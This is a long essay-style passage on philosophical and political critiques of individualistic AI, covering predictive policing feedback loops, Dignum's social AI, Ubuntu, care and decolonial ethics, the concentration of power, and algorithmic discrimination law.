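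*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested this kind of feedback by running a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and simulating what would happen if extra policing led to extra records. The algorithm predicted crime in the places it had already picked with increasing confidence. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) modelled the process as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball stands for a recorded incident in one of two districts. The colour of the ball drawn decides where a patrol goes, and if the patrol finds an incident, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. An uneven mix has no tendency to even out when the districts have equal crime, and if one district has even slightly more, its balls eventually make up nearly all of the urn and nearly every patrol goes there. The paper's remedy,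 like the analyst's division, gives less weight to incidents from places that the police visit often.

The program's model of the world is clearly at fault, though one could also blame its goal or its rationality. The program treats records as a measure of crime, although they also depend on patrols. The formula does not justify this, because P(s | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action. An agent that leaves out the effects of its own action has therefore filled in the formula wrongly. A well-designed agent might even send a patrol to Southside just to gather information, which Simon had already suggested counting as part of the pay-off.

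But choosing rationally with a bad model can be worse than following a crude rule. An agent that wrongly believes a patrol will find 50 per cent more crime in Northside expects to find the most crime by sending all ten patrols there. The proportional rule does less damage, even though it is a poor way to maximise. Critics of optimisation have a point here. A defender of the formula can't dismiss it by saying the model should have been better, because police departments have to work with the models they have.

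Correcting the model would not be enough if the goal were also wrong. Every plan in the example produces 50 recorded incidents, so if recording incidents is the only goal, even a perfectly informed agent has no reason to prefer an even split of patrols to one in which officers constantly stop people in Northside while victims in Southside never see a patrol. If the city cares about that difference, it has to include it in the agent's utilities.

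Fewer objections remain against rationality itself. The formula takes the goal as given, which was the Horkheimer school's complaint about instrumental reason, so no calculation with it will reveal that the police want the wrong thing. The formula also requires an agent. In this example the agent is the police department, and the residents are only part of its environment. Someone assigned these roles before any calculation began, and Dignum's objection is strongest when applied to that choice.

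### Whose knowledge a system contains

Somebody also decided what would count as a fact about crime. Alison Adam, a feminist critic of computing, asked about such decisions in the 1990s. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, which first appeared in 1995, Adam and Furnival (2010) complain that earlier critics of AI asked whether machines could really think but ignored race, class and gender. Philosophers often write knowledge in the form "S knows that p", where S can be anyone, and Adam and Furnival ask who S is.

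Their main example is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff typed in facts that everybody supposedly knows, so that programs would stop making absurd mistakes such as asking a male patient whether he is pregnant. One such fact was that a driver who exceeds the speed limit by less than five miles an hour is unlikely to get a ticket. In *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, Keyes and Creel (2022) recount Adam's reply, from her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, that the chance of a ticket also depends on the driver's sex, age and race and on the type of car, so the rule reflects the experience of some drivers more than others. Cyc's builders stored such statements as knowledge and labelled minority views as beliefs, though their name for the collection of unlabelled facts did describe it as the world as they believed it to be.

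Adam found a similar problem in Soar, a problem-solving system that Allen Newell started. Its designers had studied how people solve problems, but their subjects were a few young male students at one American institute.

Modern machine-learning systems learn from sources such as Wikipedia, Flickr and large collections of web pages, rather than from facts entered by hand. Keyes and Creel argue that Adam's question still applies, because these sources represent the people who contribute to them. They also warn against simply adding the people who are missing. When critics complained that face recognition worked badly on some groups, companies used the complaint to justify collecting images of more varied faces, which extended their surveillance to more people.

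In the patrol example, the police records contain what officers saw. People in Southside know about crimes that no officer recorded, and a survey of victims would have exposed the error as well as the analyst's division did. Adam and Furnival would probably want more than a survey, since they consider stricter use of neutral methods too timid a remedy for bias. Neutral methods seem good enough for estimating crime rates in the two districts, but they can't settle what belongs in the records. If patrols look for street drug sales and never for unpaid wages, the corrected figures will compare the districts only on drug sales.

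Keyes and Creel also describe the kind of legal program Adam preferred, which would show a woman past cases like her own and let her judge whether to go ahead. Most systems of the time instead predicted whether a case would succeed. Adam's approach treats the user as having knowledge that the program lacks. But it may leave out what she most wants to know, since a woman deciding whether to spend her savings on a lawsuit could reasonably ask for the odds.

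### Three kinds of individualism

Critics use "individualistic" for several ideas that people can hold separately. Single-agent modelling means building one system and testing it on its own. Explanatory individualism, which philosophers usually call methodological individualism, means explaining social phenomena such as crime rates or markets through the choices of individuals. Moral individualism is the view that the interests and rights of individual people come first.

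Giving individuals moral priority, explaining social outcomes by individual choices, and modelling intelligence as a single reasoner are three separate ideas. A human rights lawyer may put individuals first and still explain segregation by how institutions work. An economist who designs an auction models hundreds of agents at once and explains the result by their separate bids, without needing a view about what ultimately matters. Dignum tends to treat the three ideas together. She connects the single reasoning machine with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and says that AI depends on individualistic theories of intelligence, rationality and human nature.

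To support her claim that current AI prevents an understanding of society, she needs to reject only single-agent modelling, and only as a way of studying AI's effects. The patrol program performs very well when tested by itself. It forecasts that Northside will produce 60 per cent of next week's records, and Northside does. One can see the mistake only by studying the program together with the patrols and the people who keep the records.

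She doesn't need to reject explanatory individualism. Every step in the patrol example is a decision by a police chief, an officer or a programmer, and a social scientist could explain the result from those decisions by tracing how each one affected the next. The same is true of Winner's tomato harvester.

The critique also doesn't require giving up moral individualism. The most natural complaint about the patrols is that officers keep stopping individual people because of where they live. Some relational philosophers hold that relationships or communities matter in their own right, and people who agree have another reason to want a different kind of AI. But a convinced liberal can accept everything Dignum says about feedback.

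### The rational individual in law

Ericson and colleagues are more critical of the liberal view. They trace the idea of the rational individual through European law, where they think it does further harm. Legislators have to make assumptions about the people they govern, and Ericson and colleagues argue that Western lawmakers started with the market they wanted and worked back to the kind of person who could operate in it. This person knows her own interests, understands her options and can give binding consent. Designers of AI then used her as a model for the machine, and policymakers assumed that she would be its user.

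The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows a company to process personal data if the person agrees. Ericson and colleagues object that AI systems are too complex for most people to know what they are agreeing to, and that one person's consent affects others. Suppose a thousand people in the bank's poorer district let the bank see how they spend their money. The bank finds patterns that hold across the district and uses them to refuse a loan to a neighbour who shared nothing, without breaching her consent.

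This is a good argument against relying on consent, but it covers only part of the GDPR. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing data, and some duties, such as collecting no more data than the purpose requires, apply even when a person has consented.

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Ericson and colleagues call this approach "posed vulnerability" because a person counts as vulnerable only if the law puts her in a category. She may find the label humiliating. Everyone outside the categories is held responsible for their own decisions, so a healthy, well-paid engineer is presumed to be the equal of a company with a thousand data analysts. The paper's alternative is to treat dependence on others as the normal human condition.

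Ericson and colleagues go too far when they say that the Act has no framework for risks to groups or to society. The Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which it defines to include harm to society as a whole. Its treatment of predictive policing supports them better. The Act bans predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban doesn't cover a program that ranks districts. A woman in Northside could complain whenever an officer stopped her, and a court might find each stop lawful. To show what was wrong, she would have to compare hundreds of stops in both districts. A residents' association with the right to inspect and contest the patrol plan would have a much better chance of showing it. The association would still be protecting individuals, which suggests that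 the fault lies more in leaving each person to defend herself than in valuing individuals.

### What defenders of rational choice can answer

A utility function need not be selfish. Suppose the city scores each patrol plan by the incidents it finds, minus a burden on residents. The burden rises with the square of the number of patrols in a district, because people mind the tenth patrol more than the first. Sending all ten patrols to Northside imposes a burden of 100, splitting them six and four imposes 52 (36 + 16), and splitting them five and five imposes 50. Since every plan finds 50 incidents, a rational agent with these utilities divides the patrols evenly. The formula can therefore account for other people's welfare, but somebody has to choose the weights. If the police choose them, residents still have no control over how much their welfare counts. Simon's idea of a minimum for each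 party would give residents some control, as long as they set their own minimum.

Researchers have also studied groups of agents for decades. Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. Social choice theory deals with ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision, as in voting. Virginia Dignum helped to build the branch of computer science that applies these theories to software, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) recommends that work to the companies now building agents out of language models. In one of the paper's examples, delivery trucks bid for packages. Each truck calculates its delivery cost from its position and route, and the lowest bidder gets the job. In another, programs arrange meetings for their owners. A program could cheat by offering only its owner's favourite time, so the rules might require a minimum number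 of options and keep the votes secret until everyone has voted.

These examples complicate her earlier criticism. The trucks are rational agents, each pursuing its own objective, and the good result comes from the rules of the auction. Explanatory individualism can account for this. Dignum and Dignum instead reject the habit of designing and judging one agent at a time, which they say leads to "individualistic AI models". They also blame their own research community for failing to make its results known.

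Their treatment of social norms departs further from the formula. People understand norms partly by knowing when to break them, so fixed constraints written by a programmer wouldn't fully capture them. Most people accept, for example, that a man may speed if his partner is about to give birth. Dignum and Dignum doubt that language models can learn this from data, because violations are rare and varied and the data come mainly from Western societies. A utility theorist could reply that the man weighs a small risk against a large benefit. That describes his decision, but it doesn't explain why the neighbours would forgive him and not a commuter who was late for work.

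Even in a social model, somebody chooses the objective. Dignum and Dignum note that the owner of the delivery trucks can aim for the shortest average delivery time, the shortest wait for the slowest package or the lowest fuel consumption. If he aims for the shortest average, a remote village may wait all week. The researchers therefore ask who defines the norms and whose objectives the system pursues. The owner can use game theory to work out how to reach any of these targets, but the villagers need a say in which one he picks.

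Another reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle its worth. Dignum links the rational agent to Descartes, and Ericson and colleagues link it to the Enlightenment and a "colonialist West". But mathematicians developed probability theory largely to solve gambling problems, and doctors are right to use it. Origins can still suggest where to look for mistakes. Soar's designers learned from young male students, which is a reason to test their theory on other people. If the theory held for them too, the students' sex would no longer count against it.

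Language models raise a different difficulty, because they learn from text that millions of people wrote. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent individuals. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. If they are right, the most important AI of the past few years doesn't fit the picture Dignum criticises. But they also support her conclusion, since they want social scientists to help study these systems as part of society.

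The comparison with print explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than it explains what people do with the model. Companies now give language models goals and tools and let them take actions a library can't, such as booking flights. A system that millions of people unknowingly helped to write may therefore work as a single agent for one customer. Its collective origin also doesn't make its knowledge representative. Dignum and Dignum point out that on disputed topics such as vaccination, a model may reflect the views of whoever has written the most. And the contributors don't own the model, just as California's farmers didn't own the university research that their taxes helped to fund.

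### What AI's progress does to the argument

In 2022 Dignum described AI as a technology that automates "simple, lesser" tasks and is largely incapable of understanding meaning. The part about simple tasks is now out of date. The writer Ben Tarnoff observes in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* (2026) that tools such as Claude Code have permanently changed how people write software, and that people in the technology industry tend to regard programming as the hardest thing a human can do.

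Dignum's view has also changed. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she accepts that AI already outperforms people at particular tasks, such as analysing some medical images faster than radiologists. Her book *The AI Paradox*, published in February 2026, argues that the more AI can do, the more clearly we see what is irreplaceable about human intelligence. In a short essay about the book, also titled *The AI Paradox* (2026), she writes that people combine social understanding, moral judgment and responsibility, while machines recognise patterns and simulate expression without understanding meaning.

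Some of these claims are about AI's performance and can go out of date again. According to Tarnoff's review, the book lists complex reasoning and reasoning about how concepts are related as hard for AI. A system that can write and repair a large program is doing both. The claim about responsibility is safer because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. A court can fine the bank for an unlawful refusal, but fining the score would make no sense, however accurate it became. Whether language models understand anything is still in dispute, and Tarnoff thinks Dignum treats the question as more settled than it is.

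Her objection to individualism now extends to artificial general intelligence, the AI companies' goal of a machine that equals or surpasses people at nearly everything. In an interview with the Carnegie Council in July 2026, she called this goal "very anthropomorphic and individualistic", since it assumes one machine that does everything by itself. She said that if superintelligence means being more intelligent than any one person, people who work together already have it. This is a fair reminder that science and government are joint efforts, but it is less reassuring than she suggests, because companies can also make many copies of a model work together.

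Her argument about power doesn't depend on any of these limits. In the essay she says that a small number of actors have disproportionate influence over AI, and that without deliberate intervention it will amplify existing inequalities. The Kirkus review of *The AI Paradox* quotes the book as saying that people should worry more about "those who develop, own and deploy these systems" than about the machines. All of this could be true however capable the systems are. For example, a crude credit score can shut a district out of borrowing if every bank uses it.

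If anything, more capable AI makes the argument about power more urgent. Tarnoff thinks investors can earn an acceptable return on their spending only if AI puts large numbers of people out of work. If AI could do only simple jobs, skilled workers would keep their bargaining power and could take some comfort from Dignum's confidence that human beings can't be replaced. But to replace a worker, an employer needs only a machine that does the work he pays her for.

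Tarnoff's other criticism is harder to reconcile with Dignum's view. She reasons that people can control AI because they make it, and she compares it to a car that needs brakes and seat belts. Tarnoff replies that an engineer can open up a car and see how it works, whereas the makers of a language model can't say precisely why it gave a particular answer. He would confine such systems to certain uses. His point also bears on the claim that AI strengthens its owners, which seems to assume that they can direct it. But they may not need to direct it perfectly, since a bank can profit from a score it doesn't understand.

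## Relational, feminist, Ubuntu and decolonial proposals

Dignum wants to keep the rational agent and add to it. She expands Russell and Norvig's grid from four boxes to nine by adding social or collective reasoning alongside human-like and rational reasoning, and change alongside thinking and acting. She includes change because a system's actions alter people and their surroundings, which affects what everyone decides next.

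She describes change most directly from the human-like and rational sides. Her remarks on values, norms and joint action suggest what belongs in the collective boxes. The bank examples are hypothetical.

| New box | What it would contain | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like change | AI that improves people's performance instead of replacing them | The loan officer decides, and the software shows her similar past loans |
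| Rational change | Institutions that improve the results of rational behaviour | All lenders report repaid loans as well as defaults, so that borrowers can build a record |
| Collective thinking | Reasoning from a group's values and norms | The software takes account of neighbours who guarantee each other's debts |
| Collective acting | Joint efforts in which other people are a help, not an obstacle | The bank and a residents' savings club decide on loans together |
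| Collective change | The loop between decisions and the community they affect | Analysts estimate what five years of refusals would do to local shops and wages |

The test of success would change too. A firm can test a credit score by checking how well it would have predicted repayment of past loans. Suppose the bank refuses loans to so many shopkeepers in the poorer district that ten shops close, and their workers fall behind on their own loans. The score will look accurate because, like the patrol program's forecasts, it helped cause what it predicted. An analyst who studied collective change would count the closures against the score.

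The grid is a useful reminder, but change is an odd addition to it. Thinking and acting are things a system does, but every system changes something, whatever its designer intended, so it is better to treat change as a question to ask about all the other boxes than as a separate kind of AI. The grid also gives no way to tell good changes from bad ones. A score that leads a whole district to give up on borrowing has changed the community too. Dignum turns to Ubuntu and feminist ethics for a standard of right and wrong.

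### Ubuntu and the capacity for community

Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas, best known for the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Metz (2011) explains that the maxim means people need each other to survive, but also that one can be more or less of a person and becomes more of one by living in community with others.

Metz builds a moral theory from two parts of community, identifying with others and showing them solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", feel pride or shame at what the group does, and work towards shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake. Either can occur alone. Workers and managers may share a project without much sympathy, and an anonymous donor may help people she shares nothing with. A communal relationship has both, and Metz thinks "friendship", in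 a broad sense, is a fair English word for it.

On this theory, people act rightly when they honour such relationships, rather than when they produce as many of them as possible. A doctor who killed one healthy patient and gave her organs to three others might increase the number of friendships in the world, but he would still act wrongly because killing her is an extremely unfriendly way to treat her.

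Metz holds that people have dignity because they can identify with others and care about them, whereas followers of Kant hold that they have it because they can govern themselves. In his view, people keep their dignity even when they don't use this capacity, as with a prisoner in solitary confinement or a scoundrel. Treating an innocent person in a very unfriendly way violates her human rights, but force is permissible against someone when it is necessary to prevent or correct her own comparable unfriendliness. Kidnapping an innocent person therefore violates her rights, while quarantining someone who has a deadly disease and refuses to isolate herself need not.

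Dignum quotes this account of dignity and then borrows a rule from clinical ethics that permits breaching an ethical principle if the breach is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships. She offers it as a supplement to the usual approaches in AI ethics.

Suppose a clinic's software finds that a woman with drug-resistant tuberculosis sings in a choir of thirty people. She has asked the clinic to tell nobody. A doctor who starts from autonomy will say that her medical history is hers to share. But the other singers' autonomy matters too, and they can't avoid a risk they don't know about. Most autonomy-based views would let the clinic warn them if the danger was serious and nothing less intrusive would work, but would have it reveal as little as possible. The clinic would ask the singers to come for a test without naming her.

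Under the borrowed rule, the clinic has to guess how the choir will behave. The clinic may name her if the singers would bring her food and visit when it was safe, but not if they would shun her. If kindness is 60 per cent likely, the rule lets the clinic name her despite a 40 per cent chance that she loses her friends and perhaps her job. The rule accounts for how likely an improvement is but not for how bad the alternative would be. It also gives a woman with kind friends less privacy than a woman with cruel ones.

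Metz's own theory gives a better answer. A patient who stays at home while she is infectious has done nothing unfriendly, so the clinic could hardly justify revealing her illness, even if the choir might take it well. If she keeps going to rehearsals, the clinic may do what is necessary to protect the singers, and a warning without her name would probably be enough. This is close to the autonomy-based answer. The main difference is that the doctor has a further reason to help her tell the choir herself, because keeping her illness secret cuts her off from people who might care for her. The borrowed rule resembles the maximising that Metz rejected in the organ case, and Dignum would do better to drop it and keep Metz's account of dignity.

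Sabelo Mhlambi argues more generally that AI's development has depended on a traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), he thinks a person is marked instead by the effort to strengthen relations between people. *From Rationality to Relationality* (Mhlambi 2020) concludes that the harms of automated decisions are in essence violations of this relational personhood. At present, a borrower who is refused a loan has to show that her score was wrong. On Mhlambi's view, she could object even to an accurate score if it kept her from taking part in the life of her town.

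His approach would also slow the work down. In an interview summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he said that a process which seeks fairness and consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine. That is probably true for a credit score, but less so for a program that detects tuberculosis, because people may fall ill while the discussion goes on.

### Objections to Ubuntu

Many critics consider Ubuntu too vague to guide any decision. Metz quotes a South African commentator who said that its meaning in law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a similar problem in writing on AI, where authors list familiar harms such as bias and loss of privacy, introduce Ubuntu as a counterpoint, and praise care and harmony without showing how any decision would change. Metz's version is less open to this objection than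 most because it gives a definite answer about the choir. The borrowed rule also gives a definite answer, but that answer depends almost entirely on a guess about the singers.

Another objection is that the theory protects dissenters badly. Suppose a village wants to pool everyone's health records, and one resident refuses, which disturbs the communal harmony. In *Strange Bedfellows*, the philosopher Anthony Oyowe (2013) argues that individual freedom and rights can't rest on a theory that makes such harmony the most fundamental value. Metz replied in the same journal that Oyowe had misread how the theory derives rights. Metz had already denied in his original article that community means doing what the majority wants. He also wrote there that communal relationships are valuable partly because people enter and stay in them voluntarily, so a village that seized her records would not be honouring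 such a relationship. The theory therefore does protect her, but it does so because she could take part in communal relationships, and it counts her as less of a person if she never does.

Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi went further in their 2013 article *The End of Ubuntu*, arguing that the ethic belonged to small, close-knit communities and that South Africa's elite had revived an idealised version of it for a society that no longer lives that way. Metz answers that he isn't describing how anyone used to live. Precolonial peoples had various languages and values, so anyone who speaks of Ubuntu today has to choose an interpretation, and he sees nothing wrong with choosing the one that fits our best moral understanding.

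That answer leads to the question of in what sense the theory is African, which Lucy Allais (2022) raises in *Humanness and Harmony*. She also questions whether a single value can support human rights. The theory's origin matters a great deal because many scholars, as Yilma (2025) notes in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, turn to Ubuntu as a remedy for an AI ethics that is too centred on the West. The more freely a philosopher reworks the tradition, the less the theory will serve that purpose, though this would not matter to people who wanted only a good guide to cases like the choir.

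### Care, situated knowledge and relational ethics

Feminist philosophers reached similar conclusions by another route. The ethics of care owes much to Carol Gilligan's book *In a Different Voice* (1982), which describes how a psychologist asked two eleven-year-olds whether a man should steal the drug that would save his dying wife if he couldn't afford it. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy wondered whether the man could borrow the money, and what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. The standard scale of moral development rated Jake higher. Gilligan thought that Amy had seen a different problem, how to maintain several people's relationships, and that the scale did not account for it.

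Credit scoring treats an application as Jake would, as one question with one answer. A designer who thought like Amy would ask what else the bank and the applicant could arrange, such as a smaller loan or later payments. To judge the system, she would want to know what happened to the people it turned away.

People care most about those they know, which is a problem for an ethics based on care. The bank's old loan officers, who approved more applicants from the richer district, may have been very caring towards people like themselves. The political theorist Joan Tronto tried to meet this objection by treating care as a public responsibility and judging it partly by how the person who receives it responds. Her test would expose an officer who helps only his friends, provided somebody asks the other applicants. A bank couldn't use it to decide how to divide a limited sum among people who all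 need it, and impartial rules are better for that.

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applied relational thinking to machine learning in her 2021 article *Algorithmic Injustice*. She wants designers to start with the people a system harms most, to seek understanding before prediction, and to expect ideas of fairness to change. Dignum draws on Birhane to argue that removing bias from a system's data is not enough, and that designers need to understand the system's context. In Dignum's account, relational ethics grew out of care ethics and replaces trying to solve an ethical "problem" with asking the ethical "question", since what is right can depend on the time, place and people involved.

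Birhane's preference for understanding over prediction has practical consequences. A researcher can predict loan defaults from a pattern alone, such as people on certain streets paying late. To understand the pattern, she might visit those streets and learn that the main employer pays wages on the fifth of the month, while the bank collects on the first. The bank could then move the collection date, whereas a more accurate score would only have helped it refuse these people loans more reliably.

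Relational ethics is more useful for deciding whether to build a system, and what it should do, than for deciding single cases. A bank with a thousand applications a day can't investigate the context of each. And if what is right depends on the people involved, an officer can treat two similar applicants differently and say that their relationships differed. Applicants have good reason to want rules they can know in advance.

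Donna Haraway, a historian of science, introduced the term "situated knowledges" in 1988. She argued that nobody sees the world from nowhere, because every observer has a particular body, position and set of instruments. Dignum cites Catherine D'Ignazio, who compares data graphics with maps, which have long been used to exercise power. On this view, a designer should state whose view the data represent and what they leave out. Haraway thought that admitting one's position makes a claim more accountable. It doesn't follow from her argument that the bank's view of the poorer district is as good as everyone else's, and she also warned against romanticising the view of the powerless.

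### Relationships that a machine can imitate

Some philosophers give relationships an even larger role, holding that human beings have moral status because of the interactions through which people come to respect one another, and not because of any trait. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) points out a difficulty for this view, since companies purposely design social AI, such as social robots, to evoke moral responses by imitating the interactions that matter between people. If interaction alone determined moral status, a man who felt close to a chatbot would have a reason to treat it as a friend. People also misjudge each other, and a slave owner's indifference did not deprive anyone of moral status. The article concludes that we need further grounds for telling proper relations from improper ones.

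Metz can supply such a ground, because he looks for a capacity to identify with others and to help them for their own sake. A program that remembers a user's birthday because its maker profits from loyal users has given no evidence of that capacity. But the capacity is a trait, and these philosophers had hoped to avoid relying on traits. It may also be hard to detect, since a machine can show outward signs of caring. Even so, designers shouldn't take a user's attachment to their product as proof that the relationship is good for the user.

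### Decolonial AI

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, ask who had power over whom before the technology arrived. Two of them then worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the third at Oxford. They use the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, for instance in work, law and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They look for it in automated decisions, data work, the testing of unfinished systems, international rules for AI, and development projects.

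Mohamed and colleagues' clearest example is testing. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They say the company meant to use the tools later in American and British elections, although the Kenyan election came after the American one of 2016. In New Zealand, the government first targeted predictive child welfare programs at Māori, who have long experienced institutional racism. Researchers call it "ethics dumping" when an organisation exports harmful practices to people with less protection.

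Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. One is for engineers to adopt what the AI researcher Philip Agre called a critical technical practice, which means questioning their own assumptions as they build a system. For example, American hospitals used an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by how much their treatment had cost, and it turned away Black patients more often than white ones. An engineer following this practice would have asked early on whether cost was a good measure of need.

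They also recommend "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of power learn from those at its edges. For example, after users exposed faults in a program that rated comments for toxicity, its developers improved later releases and documented the changes. The third tactic is to build political communities strong enough to contest a system or have it withdrawn, so a decolonial test of success would include whether the people affected can get rid of it.

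Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had already objected to such uses of the word in a 2012 essay, *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor*. For them, decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous peoples. They argued that scholars who apply the word to better teaching or research methods relieve settlers' guilt without asking them to give anything up. Mohamed and colleagues separate territorial decolonisation from "structural" decolonisation, the undoing of colonial patterns in economics, language and thought, and say they mean the structural kind. The distinction clarifies their usage but doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a company can document its software while giving up very little.

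Colonial history also fits some of their cases much better than others. It applies literally to the Māori families, who were dealing with a state that colonisers had founded on their ancestors' land. Describing technology companies as a "metropole", or colonial centre, with consumers on the periphery is a metaphor, because a London banker who buys a phone is not a colonial subject. Mohamed and colleagues concede that such pairs can oversimplify, and they warn against speaking for the oppressed.

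This history is more helpful in choosing a remedy than in diagnosing the problem. Comparing patients' costs with their health is enough to find the fault in the hospital algorithm, and weak laws might explain Cambridge Analytica's choice of countries without any mention of empire. But a family that has distrusted welfare officials for generations may refuse to cooperate even with an accurate program, and a designer who doesn't know why may mistake the refusal for a sign of risk.

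### Rejecting general intelligence as the goal

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the leading AI companies' main goal of building a single autonomous intelligence that surpasses people. They think this goal leads researchers to compete with human workers, to prize machines that run without human help, and to put vast resources under the control of a few engineers. They want many kinds of technology that complement people, draw on wide participation and build on each other. Dignum similarly notes that biologists stopped seeing evolution as a ladder, and asks AI researchers to adopt a branching view of intelligence.

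Siddarth and colleagues' argument against building AI to compete with people is partly economic. A machine that is much worse than people at a task replaces nobody, and one that is much better often does what people could not have done. A machine near human level replaces workers while adding little to output. They conclude that researchers who aim at human parity have chosen the least productive target. They prefer projects like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which helps medical researchers by predicting the shapes of proteins, a task at which computers were already better than people. The weakness of this argument is that a machine often has to reach human level before it can exceed it.

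Siddarth and colleagues also argue that autonomous systems are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting its goal once a system optimises it. Social media companies, for example, have spread outrage by maximising clicks. Anti-capitalist critics would blame the profit motive, but Siddarth and colleagues put part of the blame on the habit of reducing complex aims to simple numbers, because clicks are a poor guide even to profit over a user's lifetime. This is a good point, although a firm under pressure to show quick results may still prefer a number it can measure soon.

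To show how concentrated control has become, they cite GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed with about 150 employees and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. They conclude that so few people have rarely directed so much capital, and compare OpenAI with the Soviet planning agency. They argue that a small group of engineers, like the Soviet planners, can't take in what people on the ground know.

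They overstate their case when they say that autonomy "necessarily implies" central control, since a small autonomous program can run on a home computer. They also underestimated general systems. In 2021 they wrote that this kind of AI "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity", and that there was little support for the idea of intelligence as a universally applicable quality. Single models have since become good at programming, mathematics and much else. This weakens the argument that the goal is unproductive, but not the objection that very few people set it.

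Siddarth and colleagues propose that companies recognise and pay the people whose data they use, and that communities have a collective say over models built from their data. Companies would also report how each technology affects the distribution of economic and political power, much as they now report on the environment. They cite personal computers, Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as evidence that an alternative exists. They admit that they have no measure of what the pluralist approaches achieve together, but say this is part of their argument, because current research programmes don't try to measure such value. That may be so, but without such a measure nobody can say whether the alternative works better.

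Collectives can also develop hierarchies. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) let AI agents draw a shared picture. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see the whole picture, and all had equal rank. At first, 25 agents made elaborate separate drawings. When Auber limited how much they could describe, they began to imitate each other, and some got more attention than others. He then had the agents predict how the picture would develop and showed them all which agents predicted best. The best predictors gained followers, and the ranking reinforced itself.

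Auber calls these experiments preliminary, and publishing a ranking nearly invites a hierarchy. But he has also seen influence become unequal in sessions with people. In a kindergarten class, one child drew a small house and the others soon copied it. At the Centre Pompidou in Paris, a visibly homeless man left his square black, and everyone else arranged their patterns around it. Influence doesn't always follow existing status, but people who start as equals can still end up with unequal influence. Auber proposes making these differences visible so that participants can contest them. A pluralist can readily accept this if she doesn't assume a cooperative will govern itself fairly without rules.

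### What a designer could do tomorrow

The engineer who maintains the bank's score could follow Dignum by adding a chart, next to the one for accuracy, that shows what has happened to shops and wages in the districts where the bank refuses the most people. She could apply Metz's theory by removing any step that reveals one customer's debts to another without consent, and by rewriting the refusal letter to include a reason and the name of someone to talk to. She would postpone the next version until applicants from both districts had discussed it if she agreed with Mhlambi.

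A care ethicist would tell her to phone twenty refused applicants, ask what they did next, and let the software offer smaller loans or later payment dates. Birhane would want her to find out why people miss payments before she adds another variable. She could apply situated knowledge by attaching a page to the score that lists who collected the data, from whom, and which kinds of applicants are missing. As a decolonial engineer, she would check where her firm tests unfinished versions and refuse to test abroad anything that would be illegal at home. Siddarth and colleagues would have her compare loan officers who use the score with those who don't, instead of comparing the score with loan officers.

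She could do some of this on her own authority, and her manager might agree to most of the rest. But she can't give the residents the power to have the score withdrawn. The bank would have to give up some of its control, or a legislature would have to force it to.

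## Three rival views: reform, wider access and new concentration

Reformers think that audits, fairness rules and laws like those on lending can correct most of what is wrong with AI. Since the 1970s, American law has taken some control away from banks by forbidding lenders to discriminate by race or sex and requiring them to give refused applicants a reason. Other people put their hope in cheap AI, because it gives everyone abilities that only the rich could buy before. A third group thinks the critics underestimate the danger, since advanced AI could give enormous power to people or machines that have little of it today.

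### Questioning an algorithm

Discrimination by a person is hard to prove. A loan officer who looks down on the poorer district can lie about her reasons. She may not know them herself, because people make many choices automatically and invent the explanation afterwards. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that courts can find discrimination more easily when an algorithm is involved, provided the law requires its builders to keep records.

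People tend to confuse two programs used in automated screening. The screener gives each applicant a score. The trainer builds the screener from past data by searching for the rule that best predicts an outcome the builders have chosen. Nobody can tell what a screener will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can run it. She can enter the same application twice, changing only the address, and see whether the score changes, which she can't do with a loan officer. She can also inspect what the builders gave the trainer, including the past cases and the outcome it had to predict.

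If approval rates differ between the bank's two districts, she can look for the cause. The bank may have told the trainer to predict late-fee profits instead of whether applicants would repay. It may have left out information that would help poorer applicants, such as years of rent paid on time. Or the cause may lie outside the bank, because people in one district earn less. A court needs to know the cause before it can decide whether the bank has broken the law.

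Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a college may treat applicants more fairly if its algorithm uses their race. Suppose that prejudiced teachers rate Black students one point lower, out of ten, than white students who go on to earn the same grades. A program with data on race can learn from past grades that a Black student's seven is equivalent to a white student's eight, whereas a program without it has to treat every seven the same. But American courts are suspicious of decisions that take race into account, and since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, it is very doubtful that a college could legally do this.

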